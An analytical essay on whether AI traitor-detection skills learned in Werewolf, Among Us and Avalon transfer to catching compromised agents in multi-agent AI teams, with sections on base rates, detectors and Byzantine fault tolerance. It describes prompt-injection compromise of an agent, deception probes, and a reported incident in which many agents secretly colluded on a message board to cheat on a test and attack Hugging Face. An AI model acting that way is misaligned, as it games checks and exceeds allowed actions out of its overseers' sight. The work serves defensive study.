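# Does traitor inference in social deduction games transfer to detecting compromised AI agents?

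## What is traitor inference, and what would it mean for it to transfer?

In social deduction games, such as Werewolf (also known as Mafia), Avalon and Among Us, some players secretly belong to an opposing side, and the others must identify them from what everyone says and does. The hidden players are werewolves, impostors or spies, depending on the game, and "traitor" here means any of them. An honest member is anyone who pursues the group's purpose, even when they make mistakes. Traitor inference is the honest members' task of estimating, from what the others say and do, how likely each of them is to be working against the group.

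AI researchers now have large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, play these games to study, train and test the models. They do this partly because the results might be useful outside the games. Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams, and an agent can turn against its team. A model that is good at catching werewolves might also be good at catching that agent, or it might only be good at Werewolf.

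### How the games work

In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play Werewolf with seven players. Two are werewolves, who know each other. The other five form the village: a Seer, a Doctor and three Villagers without special powers. Each of these five knows only their own role. Play alternates between night and day. At night the werewolves choose someone to kill, the Seer learns whether one player is a werewolf, and the Doctor protects one player without knowing whom the werewolves chose. In the morning everyone hears who died. The survivors then speak once each, in a fixed order, and vote simultaneously. The player with the most votes leaves the game without their role being revealed. The village wins once both werewolves are out, and the werewolves win as soon as they equal the others in number.

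The village has little room for error. In a sample game from Xu and colleagues, the werewolves kill one player on the first night, and two votes are enough to remove another the next day because three of the six survivors abstain. If that second player was honest, three honest players now face two werewolves, and one more successful kill ends the game.

Among Us adds physical evidence to the talk. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, had language models play a text version with five crewmates and two impostors aboard a spaceship. During the task phase, the crewmates go from room to room completing small jobs. The impostors pretend to do the same, kill crewmates, and travel through vents that only they can use. Anyone in the room sees a killing. When a player reports a body or presses the emergency button, everyone meets for three rounds of discussion and then a vote to eject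 one player. The crewmates win by ejecting both impostors or finishing all their tasks. The impostors win if 50 time steps run out first or if few enough crewmates remain. That threshold is fewer crewmates than impostors in the paper's description of the rules, but equal numbers in the impostors' prompt.

The crewmates can win just by completing their tasks, whereas a Werewolf village has to identify traitors to win. But both versions have seven members and two traitors, which makes a convenient running example.

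### One piece of evidence

Take an honest crewmate, Red. Two of the other six players are impostors, so before anything happens Red should give each of them a probability of 2/6, or one third. (An outsider looking at all seven would start from 2/7.) Then a body turns up in the electrical room, and someone mentions having seen Blue walk out of it a moment earlier. How much should this count against Blue? That depends on how often each kind of player ends up in Blue's position. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 60% of impostors would and 20% of honest crewmates would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

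P(traitor | sighting) = (0.6 × 1/3) / (0.6 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3) = 0.2 / 0.333 = 0.6

Red's suspicion of Blue rises from 33% to 60% because the sighting is three times as likely if Blue is an impostor as it is if Blue is honest. If honest crewmates turned up near bodies as often as impostors, this likelihood ratio would be one, and the sighting would not change Red's suspicion.

Traitors benefit from pushing that ratio towards one. *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) describes a ten-player game of this kind as a Bayesian signalling game. The honest players start with a prior belief about who the traitors are and update it after each message, while the three traitors choose messages to mislead them. Curvo notes that economic theory predicts all talk may become meaningless when lying carries no penalty, but the language models in these games did not reach that equilibrium. Honest players running on DeepSeek-V3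 cast 56% of their votes against traitors. Those running on GPT-4o cast only 10% against traitors, although a voter choosing at random on the first day would pick a traitor three times in eight. These figures are rough, because each model played only ten games and results varied widely between games, but they show that a group can do worse than guessing.

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, ran nine-player Werewolf with a separate module that keeps a probability of each role for every player and updates it from the events of the game. When the agents could see these probabilities, the village's win rate rose from 20.5% to 39% over 200 paired games. Gao and colleagues do not claim this as a success for explicit inference. The agents' actions matched the module's beliefs only about a fifth of the time, and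 giving the probabilities to the werewolves alone helped the village more than giving them to the village alone. The cause of the improvement remains open, and a higher win rate is not by itself evidence that the players have become better at inferring roles.

Bayes' rule applies in any setting, but its inputs depend on the setting. Red's starting figure of one third came from the rules of the game, and the 60% and 20% would have to come from experience of how impostors and crewmates behave in it. Whether traitor inference transfers depends largely on whether the expectations that a player or a detector learns in games are still right elsewhere.

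### From players to teams of AI agents

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents, typically language models with their own instructions and tools, that exchange messages to do work that a single agent would do badly or not at all. Suppose seven of them maintain a company's software. One plans, three write code, one tests it, one reads documentation on the web and one approves changes. The agent that reads documentation opens a page where an attacker has hidden instructions, and from then on it recommends a component with a security hole to the other agents. It is now a compromised agent, meaning one that works against the purpose of the deployed AI team it belongs to. An agent may be compromised because someone planted or hijacked it, because another agent's messages infected it, or because training gave it a hidden or wrong goal. The other six agents are now in something like Red's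 position.

*Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) describes several routes of attack, including tampering with the outside material that agents read, attacking the messages between agents, and attacking individual agents. Its experiment places a compromised player in eight-player Werewolf. The researchers kept the player's role but rewrote its goal, so that a Seer, for instance, tried to help the werewolves win. The largest reported fall in the village's win rate, 57%, came from a Seer compromised in this way. Such a player is not a traitor under the rules of Werewolf, because it was dealt an honest role, with the powers and trust that go with it, and worked for the other side only because its goal had been changed.

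### How to measure success

Suppose someone runs a detector on 100 games with seven players each. Of the 700 players, 200 are traitors and 500 are honest. The detector flags 160 of the traitors and 50 of the honest players.

The base rate is the share of members who are compromised before anyone has seen any evidence, here 200 out of 700, or 29%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest members whom the detector wrongly flags, here 50 out of 500, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged members who are compromised, here 160 out of 210, or 76%. The last two are easy to confuse, but they are shares of different groups, and precision changes with the base rate even if the detector stays the same.

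Many detectors produce a score rather than a verdict, and researchers often report their AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on a model's internal activations to recognise deception, and report AUROCs above 0.95 for them on what players say in Among Us. The AUROC does not set the score at which a member should be flagged, and it does not depend on the base rate, so a detector can have an excellent AUROC and poor precision.

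All of these numbers come from one setting. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other populations, adversaries, measures and settings. For example, a faultless drug trial on healthy young men can still give doctors little evidence about how the drug affects 80-year-old women.

### What might transfer, and how far

People who hope for transfer from games do not all hope for the same thing.

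Some people mean the transfer of a skill that a player has learned through training. Winning social deduction games takes at least two abilities, which *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) treats separately. Social reading is inferring hidden roles from the dialogue and one's private information, and social influence is changing the group's votes through one's own messages. Only social reading is traitor inference. A trained player may win more often because it argues better or has learned to vote with its teammates, without getting any better at telling who is lying.

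A detector built on game data, such as a probe trained on activations recorded during games of Among Us, does not play the game itself, and the model it monitors need not play well. Researchers can test whether such a detector transfers by running it on data from other settings and counting its hits and false alarms.

General findings about models could also transfer. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude from 2,054 games among 18 models that the most advanced models are gaining an advantage in deceiving but not in detecting deception. Curvo suggests much the same from only ten games with each of three models. To test whether such a finding transfers, researchers need to repeat the measurement on agents doing something other than playing a game, but they don't need to carry over any software. The finding could hold there even if every probe trained on Among Us failed outside the game, and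 the reverse is also possible.

It also matters how much the new setting differs from the one the skill, detector or finding came from. The smallest change is a new opponent in the same game. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models from the Qwen3 family against one fixed opponent, Gemma-3-27B, then tested their 4-billion-parameter model against Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used in training. A model that had only memorised how Gemma plays should do badly against the new opponent.

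Moving to a new game is a longer step. He and colleagues trained on Werewolves, Undercover and Insider, then tested on Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon, which were "held-out" games, meaning they were kept out of training. The evidence can differ a good deal between games. In Undercover, four players share a secret word and two hold a related one ("vacuum cleaner" and "lawn mower", say), and everyone describes their word in a sentence without naming it. The giveaway is a slightly odd description, whereas in Among Us it might be a broken alibi. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent KTO*, went about halfway to a new game by replacing one Werewolf role, the Guard, with a Hunter, who may shoot another player when eliminated. Even the held-out games closely resemble the training games, though. All six have a majority, a hidden side and a program that declares the winner.

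Planted-traitor tests are further removed from the games. Researchers put a saboteur into an AI team doing ordinary work, such as coding or answering questions. *Who's the Mole?* (2025) describes tests in which malicious agents do damage while appearing to keep to their assigned roles. The teams work on six benchmark datasets under three communication structures. The detection method combines questionnaires for the agents with monitoring of how they behave towards each other. One of the remedies, "Kick", removes the malicious agent from the team, much as villagers in a social deduction game remove a suspect.

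The last and largest step is transfer to live systems, where the setting changes and operators also have no list of which agents are compromised. In a game, the program records each player's true role, and in a planted-traitor test the experimenters know which agents are traitors, so someone can compute a false-positive rate in either case. When a detector flags an agent in a live system, the operators must investigate before they can tell whether it was right, and if it flags nothing, they may never learn what it missed. Evidence that a trained skill holds up against new opponents is therefore hardly evidence that the detector works in live systems, though both are claims of transfer.

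### What researchers claim for their games

Researchers often make broad claims about what these games represent, and several hedge those claims in the same paper. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso believe that Among Us is "a good proxy for how agents might function" in the real world when deception serves their goals, but they acknowledge that deception in the sandbox might work by different mechanisms from deception elsewhere. Fauchard and colleagues describe social deduction games as "a proxy for real-world mixed-motive MAS", meaning multi-agent systems whose members share some goals and not others. They reason that real groups of agents will seldom be purely cooperative, and cite auctions and climate agreements as parallels. Curvo treats the game as a model of markets, negotiations and security settings, but describes the experiments as preliminary. Gao and colleagues also look beyond Werewolf,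 but they mainly want to extend the practice of logging and auditing what agents believe, rather than the ability to identify werewolves.

The plainest statement against transfer comes from Xu and colleagues, who write that their implementation "does not directly transfer to broader applications without additional safeguards". In context, this is weaker than a flat denial of external validity. They are addressing the worry that someone might use similar techniques for manipulation or misinformation, and in the next sentence they propose that their agent could help to identify deceptive and manipulative content. Ye and colleagues similarly call bluffing in Werewolf "fundamentally different from real-world deception" when they discuss the ethics of training models to bluff, yet they also expect their training method to extend to negotiation and argumentation.

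Lying and catching liars are separate skills, so Xu and colleagues, Ye and colleagues and Curvo may be right to expect that only the second will transfer from games to the real world. In experiments by He and colleagues, a trained model kept its gains against an unfamiliar opponent when it played on the honest side, but not when it played the traitors. However, a change of opponent is the smallest step in transfer. If a werewolf's bluff is a different kind of thing from real-world deception, those who expect detection to transfer need to explain why a model that has studied only bluffs would recognise the real thing. Xu and colleagues, Ye and colleagues and Curvo report no experiments outside games, so what they expect of either skill there is a prediction.

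### Four assumptions

The games build in four assumptions on which the predictions depend.

The number of traitors is fixed, and the honest players usually know it. Xu and colleagues tell every player at the start that there are two werewolves, and the honest players in Curvo's game also know how many traitors there are.

Players in a social deduction game all know the rules, so a crewmate in Among Us knows what an impostor wants, which actions only an impostor can take, and what counts as winning.

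A game of Among Us is short, ending by step 50. Nobody joins partway through, and players keep the same roles throughout.

Finally, players are rewarded for accusing correctly. The village in Werewolf fights the werewolves mainly by voting players out, and training can add a bonus for correct votes. Xu and colleagues give a village player 300 points for winning, add 20 for each correct vote, and subtract 20 for each incorrect one.

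## How much of a player's success comes from knowing the number of traitors?

The rules of a social deduction game fix the number of traitors. This gives honest players a starting level of suspicion, and it also means that whatever they learn about one player is evidence about all the others.

In the earlier example, Red's suspicion of Blue rose from 33% to 60% after the sighting near the body. Red's probabilities for the six other players must add up to two because there are exactly two impostors. With Blue at 0.6, the other five share the remaining 1.4, so Red's suspicion of each falls from 33% to 28%, although nobody has reported anything about them.

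### Three ways to expect two traitors

An AI team's operator has no rule that fixes the number of compromised agents, but might expect two out of seven to be compromised on average. (Most operators should expect far fewer, but this figure allows a direct comparison with the game.) Each agent then starts with a 2/7, or 28.6%, chance of being compromised. To update the estimates for the other six after investigating one, the operator also needs to know how likely each possible number of compromised agents is.

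Under a fixed count, exactly two agents are compromised, as in the game. Under independent guilt, each agent has a 2/7 chance of being compromised, regardless of the others. Under an uncertain share, the operator does not know how common compromise is in this team and spreads probability over the possible shares. Beta(2,5) is a convenient distribution for this. Its mean is 2/(2+5), or 2/7, and the operator updates it by adding one to the first number for each agent found to be compromised and one to the second for each found to be honest.

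The table gives the probability that any one of the remaining agents is compromised.

| What the operator learns | Fixed count | Independent guilt | Uncertain share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 28.6% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| One agent is compromised | 16.7% | 28.6% | 37.5% |
| One agent is honest | 33.3% | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Two agents are compromised | 0% | 28.6% | 44.4% |
| Five agents are honest | 100% | 28.6% | 16.7% |

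Finding one traitor should make a player a little less suspicious of everyone else if the number of traitors is fixed, but an operator who doesn't know what share of its agents are compromised should become more suspicious of the rest. In a Werewolf game with seven players and two werewolves, catching one leaves only one among the other six, so each of them is less likely to be a werewolf than before. When the share is uncertain, each compromised agent found is evidence that the share is high, which raises the probability that the next agent checked is also compromised.

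The operator's worry is right when compromises have a common cause. If all seven agents run on the same model, a hidden instruction that hijacks one will probably work on the others. Engineers have known this problem for decades from running several copies of a service so that it survives if attackers take over some of them. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) assumes that copies fail independently, and says that under attack this requires each copy to have its own implementation of the code, operating system, password and administrator. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists a similar defence for AI teams, building them from different model families. Few of the games come close to these conditions, since their players usually run on one of a handful of models.

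Infection has the same effect. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) estimates that on a forum with more than ten agents, where every agent reads every post, one compromised agent would infect more than one other on average, even if all of them run on the most resistant model in the paper.

Finding one culprit can still lower suspicion of others outside a game. Suppose damage to a file shows that at least one of the two agents with access to it is compromised. If each agent's guilt is independent of the others', the probability that each of the two is compromised rises from 28.6% to 58.3%. If an investigation then shows that one of them is compromised, the probability for the other falls back to 28.6%. If the share of compromised agents is uncertain, it falls from 61.5% to only 37.5%. An operator can therefore reason somewhat like a Werewolf player about a particular incident, but suspicion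 falls because the incident has been explained, and it does not fall for agents unconnected to the incident.

### Two failed missions

Knowing the number of traitors matters most when it turns weak evidence into proof. In Avalon, a leader proposes a team for a mission and everyone votes on the team. The members of an approved team then secretly choose whether to support or sabotage the mission, and one act of sabotage makes it fail. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) includes a puzzle about this game. Alice, Bob, Carol, Dave and Eve are playing, and exactly two of them are spies. A mission with Alice and Bob fails, and then so does a mission with Carol and Dave. A spy on a mission sabotages it 70% of the time. The puzzle is to work out how likely each player is to be a spy.

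The two failed missions each had at least one spy, and no player was on both. Both spies were therefore on those missions, so Eve, who was on neither, cannot be a spy. Each of the other four players has a 50% chance of being one. In Rahimirad and colleagues' example, a language model instead gives all five players a 50% chance, which adds up to two and a half spies. They report that the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 get the puzzle wrong, and that larger models solve it.

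The failures no longer prove Eve innocent if the number of spies isn't fixed, even when everything else stays the same. Suppose each player is independently a spy with probability 40%, which still makes two on average. The failures raise Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave to about 65% each, while Eve stays at 40% because she was on neither mission and the players' roles are independent. If the share of spies is uncertain instead, with a Beta(2,3) distribution that also averages 40%, Eve rises to about 54%, because two failures out of two suggest that the group she belongs to has a lot of spies.

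A weaker rule would be enough to clear her. If the players knew only that there were at most two spies, the two failed missions would still account for the maximum. Proving guilt by elimination also requires a lower limit. An operator who has established that five of seven agents are honest can conclude that the other two are compromised if the rule is "exactly two", but if it is "at most two", both may be honest.

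Either way, the argument about Eve also relies on the rule that only spies can make a mission fail. Honest programmers often break software, so two broken builds would not prove sabotage.

### An Avalon agent with the count built in

Rahimirad and colleagues built an agent called GRAIL that keeps this kind of reasoning outside the language model. GRAIL plays a simplified Avalon with four Good players and two Evil ones, always on the Good side. It represents the game as a factor graph, which is a network linking unknown quantities to functions called factors. Each factor scores some combination of the unknowns, and multiplying the scores shows how plausible a complete assignment of roles is. If Rᵢ is 1 when player i is Evil and 0 when player i is Good, one of the factors is:

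f(R₁, …, R₆) = 1 if R₁ + … + R₆ = 2, and 0 otherwise

GRAIL multiplies the scores, so a zero for this count eliminates any assignment with one or three Evil players, however well it fits the rest of the evidence. GRAIL therefore uses the known count as a certainty in its inference.

Knowing the number of traitors narrows down who they could be before anyone has spoken. In six-player Avalon, a Good player faces five others, who could be Good or Evil in 32 combinations, but only ten of these contain exactly two Evil players. Compared with knowing only that each of the five is independently Evil with probability 40%, knowing the count removes about 1.5 of 4.9 bits of uncertainty, or nearly a third. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) This does not mean that knowing the count accounts for a third of wins. But Good players benefit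 from knowing exactly who is Evil, because two of the five missions need four members, and only one of the 15 possible four-player teams is entirely Good.

The remaining factors use what has happened in the game. A small neural network, trained on records of more than 100,000 games, estimates how likely each player is to be Evil from the teams, votes and results. The language model judges from the conversation whether suspicion of each player should rise, fall or stay the same, and GRAIL turns the answer into a starting probability a little above or below one half. Belief propagation then passes numbers between the factors and the roles until they settle, to approximate the most probable assignment of roles. GRAIL always accepts the first proposal. After that, it votes for a team only if it rates every member as more likely Good than Evil.

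Teams of four GRAIL agents won 75% of their games against four kinds of Evil opponent, playing 20 games against each. Teams running on the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 won 71%, or about three fewer games out of 80, and matched GRAIL against two of the four opponents. GRAIL's clearer advantage is that it produced less than a tenth as much text as any of the other language-model agents.

Rahimirad and colleagues also ran games in which three AI agents and one human were Good and two humans were Evil. The Good side won 10 of 15 games (67%) with GRAIL and 4 of 15 (27%) with OpenAI's o4-mini. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054), and the humans were novices. GRAIL's votes distinguished all-Good teams from teams with Evil players significantly better than the human players' votes did. However, its beliefs were less confident against human traitors than against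 AI ones, which Rahimirad and colleagues take as a sign that the humans were better at deceiving.

The experiments don't show how much of GRAIL's success depends on knowing the number of traitors, because every agent in them knows it. The rival agents' instructions also state that there are four Good players and two Evil ones, so the experiments compare two ways of using the same fact. Rahimirad and colleagues tested GRAIL with parts removed. Without the language model's judgements, it still won 75% of its games with an 8-billion-parameter model writing its messages. It did much worse without the graph when the language model was small. But removing the graph removes both the neural network and the count, so this result doesn't show which of them mattered. Removing only the factor for the count and replaying the games would be more informative, although the network was trained on games with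 twice as many Good players as Evil ones and may have learned some of the same information.

### Tolerating traitors without naming them

Long before language models existed, computer scientists studied how the loyal members of a group could agree on a sound plan without having to identify the traitors among them. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagine generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger, and some of whom may be traitors. The loyal generals must all adopt the same plan, and a small number of traitors must not be able to trick them into a bad one.

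No method works for three generals if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders one lieutenant to attack, and the second lieutenant says he was ordered to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell whether the second is lying or the commander gave them different orders.

A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes on the order he received, and everyone follows the majority. A lieutenant who hears "attack" from the commander, "attack" from one colleague and "retreat" from the other will attack, as will every other loyal lieutenant. He can do this without knowing whether the colleague who said "retreat" lied or received a different order from the commander. Lamport and colleagues prove that coping with up to m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so fewer than a third of the generals can be traitors. If the generals can add unforgeable signatures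 to their messages, the problem is solvable for any number of traitors.

This property is called Byzantine fault tolerance. A group of seven can tolerate at most two traitors, and the rules of the seven-player games fix the number at two. If each of seven agents were independently compromised with probability 2/7, three or more would be compromised in 32% of teams, and the guarantee would fail.

Identifying traitors is a separate problem from tolerating them, and is sometimes impossible. In *BFT Protocol Forensics*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) study how many faulty machines can be identified with cryptographic proof when there are more of them than the system was designed to tolerate. The number depends heavily on minor implementation details that don't affect security. In systems that tolerate t faults with only 2t + 1 machines on a network with reliable timing, such identification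 is impossible even for someone who can inspect every machine. The operator of an AI team might still be content to tolerate compromised agents indefinitely, whereas the villagers in Werewolf have to find the werewolves to win.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, apply the idea to teams of language models that answer questions. In each round, every agent independently scores its neighbours' answers and discards up to F of those that score below its own, where F is an upper limit on the number of unreliable neighbours. It then revises its answer using the rest. The agents do not know which neighbours are unreliable, and discarding an answer in one round does not expel the agent that gave it.

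In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues use seven agents and set F to three. Only one of the seven is an adversary. Two others are honest agents running on a weaker model, which the researchers count as Byzantine because they often make mistakes. F therefore includes both saboteurs and error-prone honest agents, so it is not a count of traitors even in principle. Traitor inference is supposed to tell these two groups apart.

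*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that teams of language models often tolerate more traitors than the classical limit of Lamport and colleagues allows, and on school mathematics problems could keep their consensus with six malicious members out of seven. This is consistent with the limit, which applies to a guarantee against anything traitors might do, because an experiment covers only what its attackers did. Lee and colleagues tested that paper's consensus method, which weights answers by each agent's stated confidence, against an adversary that always claimed complete confidence. On 30 common-sense questions, with every agent connected to every other, average accuracy fell from 69% to 14%. It stayed at about 70% with Lee and colleagues' own method.

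### Is the number of faulty members fixed and known?

Chu argues that these guarantees do not apply to networks of AI agents. One reason Chu gives is that the standard model assumes "a fixed, known number of Byzantine agents", whereas in practice the proportion can change as infections spread or attackers tamper with agents' components.

Knowing the exact number of traitors is more typical of Werewolf than of distributed computing. Lamport and colleagues' method for their generals assumes only that there are at most m traitors, and it works just as well if there are none. The set of faulty members can also change over time. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), Castro and Liskov restore every copy of a service to a clean state at regular intervals, even copies that nobody suspects. Their system can survive any number of faults over its lifetime, as long as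 fewer than a third of the copies become faulty within one short window, which can be a few minutes.

Chu's word "known" is better supported, since most methods do need the limit in advance. But Khanchandani and Wattenhofer (2021), in *Byzantine Agreement with Unknown Participants and Failures*, show that some do not. In their algorithms, each machine counts how many others it has heard from, and accepts a message once two thirds of those have repeated it. The machines need not know how many machines there are or how many are faulty, and both numbers may change. Faulty machines must still make up less than a third of the total, and messages must arrive in regular rounds. Khanchandani and Wattenhofer also prove that agreement is impossible when these numbers are unknown and timing is unreliable. *Byzantine Consensus in Abstract MAC Layer* (2023) proves a similar result for approximate agreement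 where machines do not know how long a message may take.

These corrections narrow Chu's worry about infection but don't remove it. The number of compromised agents can change without breaking the guarantee, but an infection that takes over three of seven agents between two recoveries does break it. So does a weakness that all the agents share, and Castro and Liskov concede in the 2002 paper that extra copies help little when failures are strongly correlated. This is the situation an uncertain share describes, where finding one compromised agent should make the operator more suspicious of the others.

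Another of Chu's objections is stronger. Castro and Liskov require the copies of a service to be deterministic, so that honest copies always give identical replies to the same requests, and a user can trust a reply once enough copies have sent it. Language models don't behave this way. Seven honest agents asked to write the same function may well produce seven different programs, so there may be no matching replies to wait for.

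## What changes when traitors are rare and false accusations are costly?

The rules of Werewolf guarantee that there are werewolves, so the village only has to work out who they are. The operator of a team of AI agents must first work out whether any of them is compromised, and there may well be none. Evidence that would justify a vote in the game can therefore be much too weak to justify acting against an agent.

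### One detector in two settings

Suppose a detector catches 90% of compromised members and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. The table shows its expected results in a seven-player game with two traitors and in a company with 10,000 agents, ten of them compromised.

| | Game (2 in 7) | Company (10 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised members flagged | 1.8 | 9 |
| Honest members flagged | 0.25 | 499.5 |
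| Precision | 88% | 1.8% |

The detector is as accurate in the company as in the game. It still catches 90% of compromised agents and clears 95% of honest ones, but with 9,990 honest agents, the remaining 5% means about 500 false accusations.

For half of the company's alarms to be right, there can be only as many false alarms as true ones:

9,990 × false-positive rate = 9, so false-positive rate = 0.09%

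That is about 55 times lower than 5%. Catching more of the compromised agents would hardly help, because even a detector that found all ten would have a precision of 2% if it still flagged 5% of honest agents.

A flag is 18 times as likely for a compromised member as for an honest one. By Bayes' rule, it raises the odds of guilt from 2:5 to about 7:1 in the game, and from 1:999 to about 1:55 in the company. A model that has learned from games how much weight to give a flag would assign a flagged agent in the company an 88% probability of guilt, when the correct probability is 1.8%. An operator could correct for this by using the company's base rate instead of the game's, but the rate used here, ten in 10,000, is invented, and operators of live systems don't know the real one.

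Computer security has had this problem for decades. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At one in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be right. In the published test results Axelsson examined, several detectors had false-positive rates ten to 1,000 times too high, although the best came close to what the network would need.

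Axelsson expected that so many false alarms would lead a security officer to ignore every alarm, including the true ones. No one had tested this for intrusion detection, but studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

What the detector checks also matters. Axelsson counts events, whereas the table counts agents. If a detector checks every message and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, an honest agent that sends 20 messages has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once, assuming the errors are independent.

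The operator also could not tell from the number of alarms whether the company has any compromised agents. With none, the detector would raise about 500 alarms, and chance would typically move that figure up or down by about 22. Ten compromised agents would add eight or nine alarms, too few to distinguish from chance variation.

A mass compromise would be obvious, and it can happen. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on a test, and 700 of them joined the attack. At that base rate of 58%, the imaginary detector's precision would be 96%. When compromises have a common cause, an operator may have no compromised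 agents for months and then hundreds at once.

### Why AUROC hides the problem

Because a detector's AUROC does not depend on the base rate, it is the same for the company as for the game.

The AUROC also gives very little weight to low false-positive rates. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of compromised agents caught against the false-positive rate, from 0% to 100%. The company needs a false-positive rate below about 0.1%, and that thousandth of the curve's width can contribute at most 0.001 to the area. Two detectors could have AUROCs of 0.980 and 0.979 even though one catches nearly every compromised agent at such a low false-positive rate and the other catches none. Axelsson cut off the horizontal axis of these curves at 5% in one diagram and 0.01% in another because the region of interest would otherwise have been too small to see.

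The imaginary detector would have an AUROC of about 0.98 if the scores of honest and compromised agents followed bell curves of equal width. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's probes had similar AUROCs, above 0.95, in Among Us. If the operator raised the alarm threshold until half of the alarms were right, the detector would catch only about three of the ten compromised agents.

### Choosing a suspect and deciding whether to accuse

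Suppose the company divides its 10,000 agents into about 1,430 teams of seven and makes each team vote out its most suspicious member. Even if every team with a compromised member votes one out, the votes will remove at most ten compromised agents and more than 1,400 honest ones. In a seven-player game with two traitors, equally accurate voting would always remove a traitor.

A compulsory vote depends only on how a player ranks the suspects. Someone who thinks everyone is probably a werewolf will vote for the same person as a less suspicious player with the same ranking. But a player needs roughly accurate probabilities to decide whether to accuse anyone.

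Most games don't force players to accuse anyone. Xu and colleagues let Werewolf players abstain, but a village that never votes anyone out will usually lose. Crewmates in Among Us can be more cautious because they can win without ejecting anyone.

Let p be the probability that an agent is compromised, B the gain from removing it if it is, and C the cost of removing it if it is honest. Both are measured against leaving the agent in place. Removing it is worthwhile on average if the expected gain exceeds the expected cost:

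pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(B + C)

If a wrongful removal does as much harm as a correct one does good, removing a suspect is worthwhile only when p, the probability that the suspect is a traitor, is above 50%. Xu and colleagues give equal bonuses and penalties for correct and incorrect votes, which implies the same threshold if abstaining earns nothing and we ignore how the vote affects who wins. The base rate of traitors affects p but doesn't change the threshold.

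A cheap quarantine pauses an agent while someone checks it. This costs $20 if the agent is honest and prevents $2,000 of damage if it is compromised, so pausing is worthwhile when the chance of compromise is above 20/2,020, or about 1%. A flagged agent in the company has a 1.8% chance of being compromised, so the operator should pause it. Pausing all 509 or so flagged agents prevents $18,000 of damage and costs about $10,000, even though 98% of the alarms are false. This assumes that whoever checks the agents stays attentive throughout.

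Now suppose the only available response is to shut down the service the agent runs. This costs $50,000 if the agent is honest and prevents $200,000 of damage if it is compromised, so shutting down is worthwhile only if the probability of compromise exceeds 20%. The operator should not act on a flag alone, because shutting down every flagged agent's service would cost about $25 million and prevent $1.8 million of damage.

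If a second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it will flag about eight of the nine compromised agents that the first test flagged, along with 25 of the 500 honest ones. An agent that fails both tests has a 24% chance of being compromised, which is just enough to justify a shutdown. But a second test that looks for the same signs in the same messages will probably make many of the same mistakes.

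*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses a similar dilemma. When few users are hackers, acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to alarms.

### What suspicion costs a team

Suspicion can be harmful even if nobody removes an honest agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) includes the trade-offs between security, performance and coordination in its definition of the field, and two experiments have measured similar trade-offs.

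*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents can agree on a number. Each honest agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50 and has no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, each agent proposes a number, explains its choice to everyone and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all the honest agents settle on a number that one of them started with.

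Groups of language model agents often fail to agree even without adversaries. They succeeded in 41.6% of 600 such runs, and the rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. Groups running on Qwen3-14B, the better of the two models, succeeded in 75.4% of runs when their instructions did not warn that the network might contain malicious agents, and in 59.1% when they did. The warned groups also took about twice as long to agree.

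Berdoz and colleagues describe this as the effect of merely mentioning possible adversaries. However, the prompt in their appendix for the more successful groups says that every agent is honest and adds "trust them!" The gap of 16 percentage points is therefore between a warning and a reassurance, and the experiment doesn't show how agents would do with neither. The warned agents' instructions are also inconsistent about whether all agents must propose the same number or only the honest ones. An agent that took the stricter version literally might have held out longer.

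When Berdoz and colleagues added one to four real adversaries to groups of eight honest agents, the groups also often ran out of time, but they rarely agreed on a bad number.

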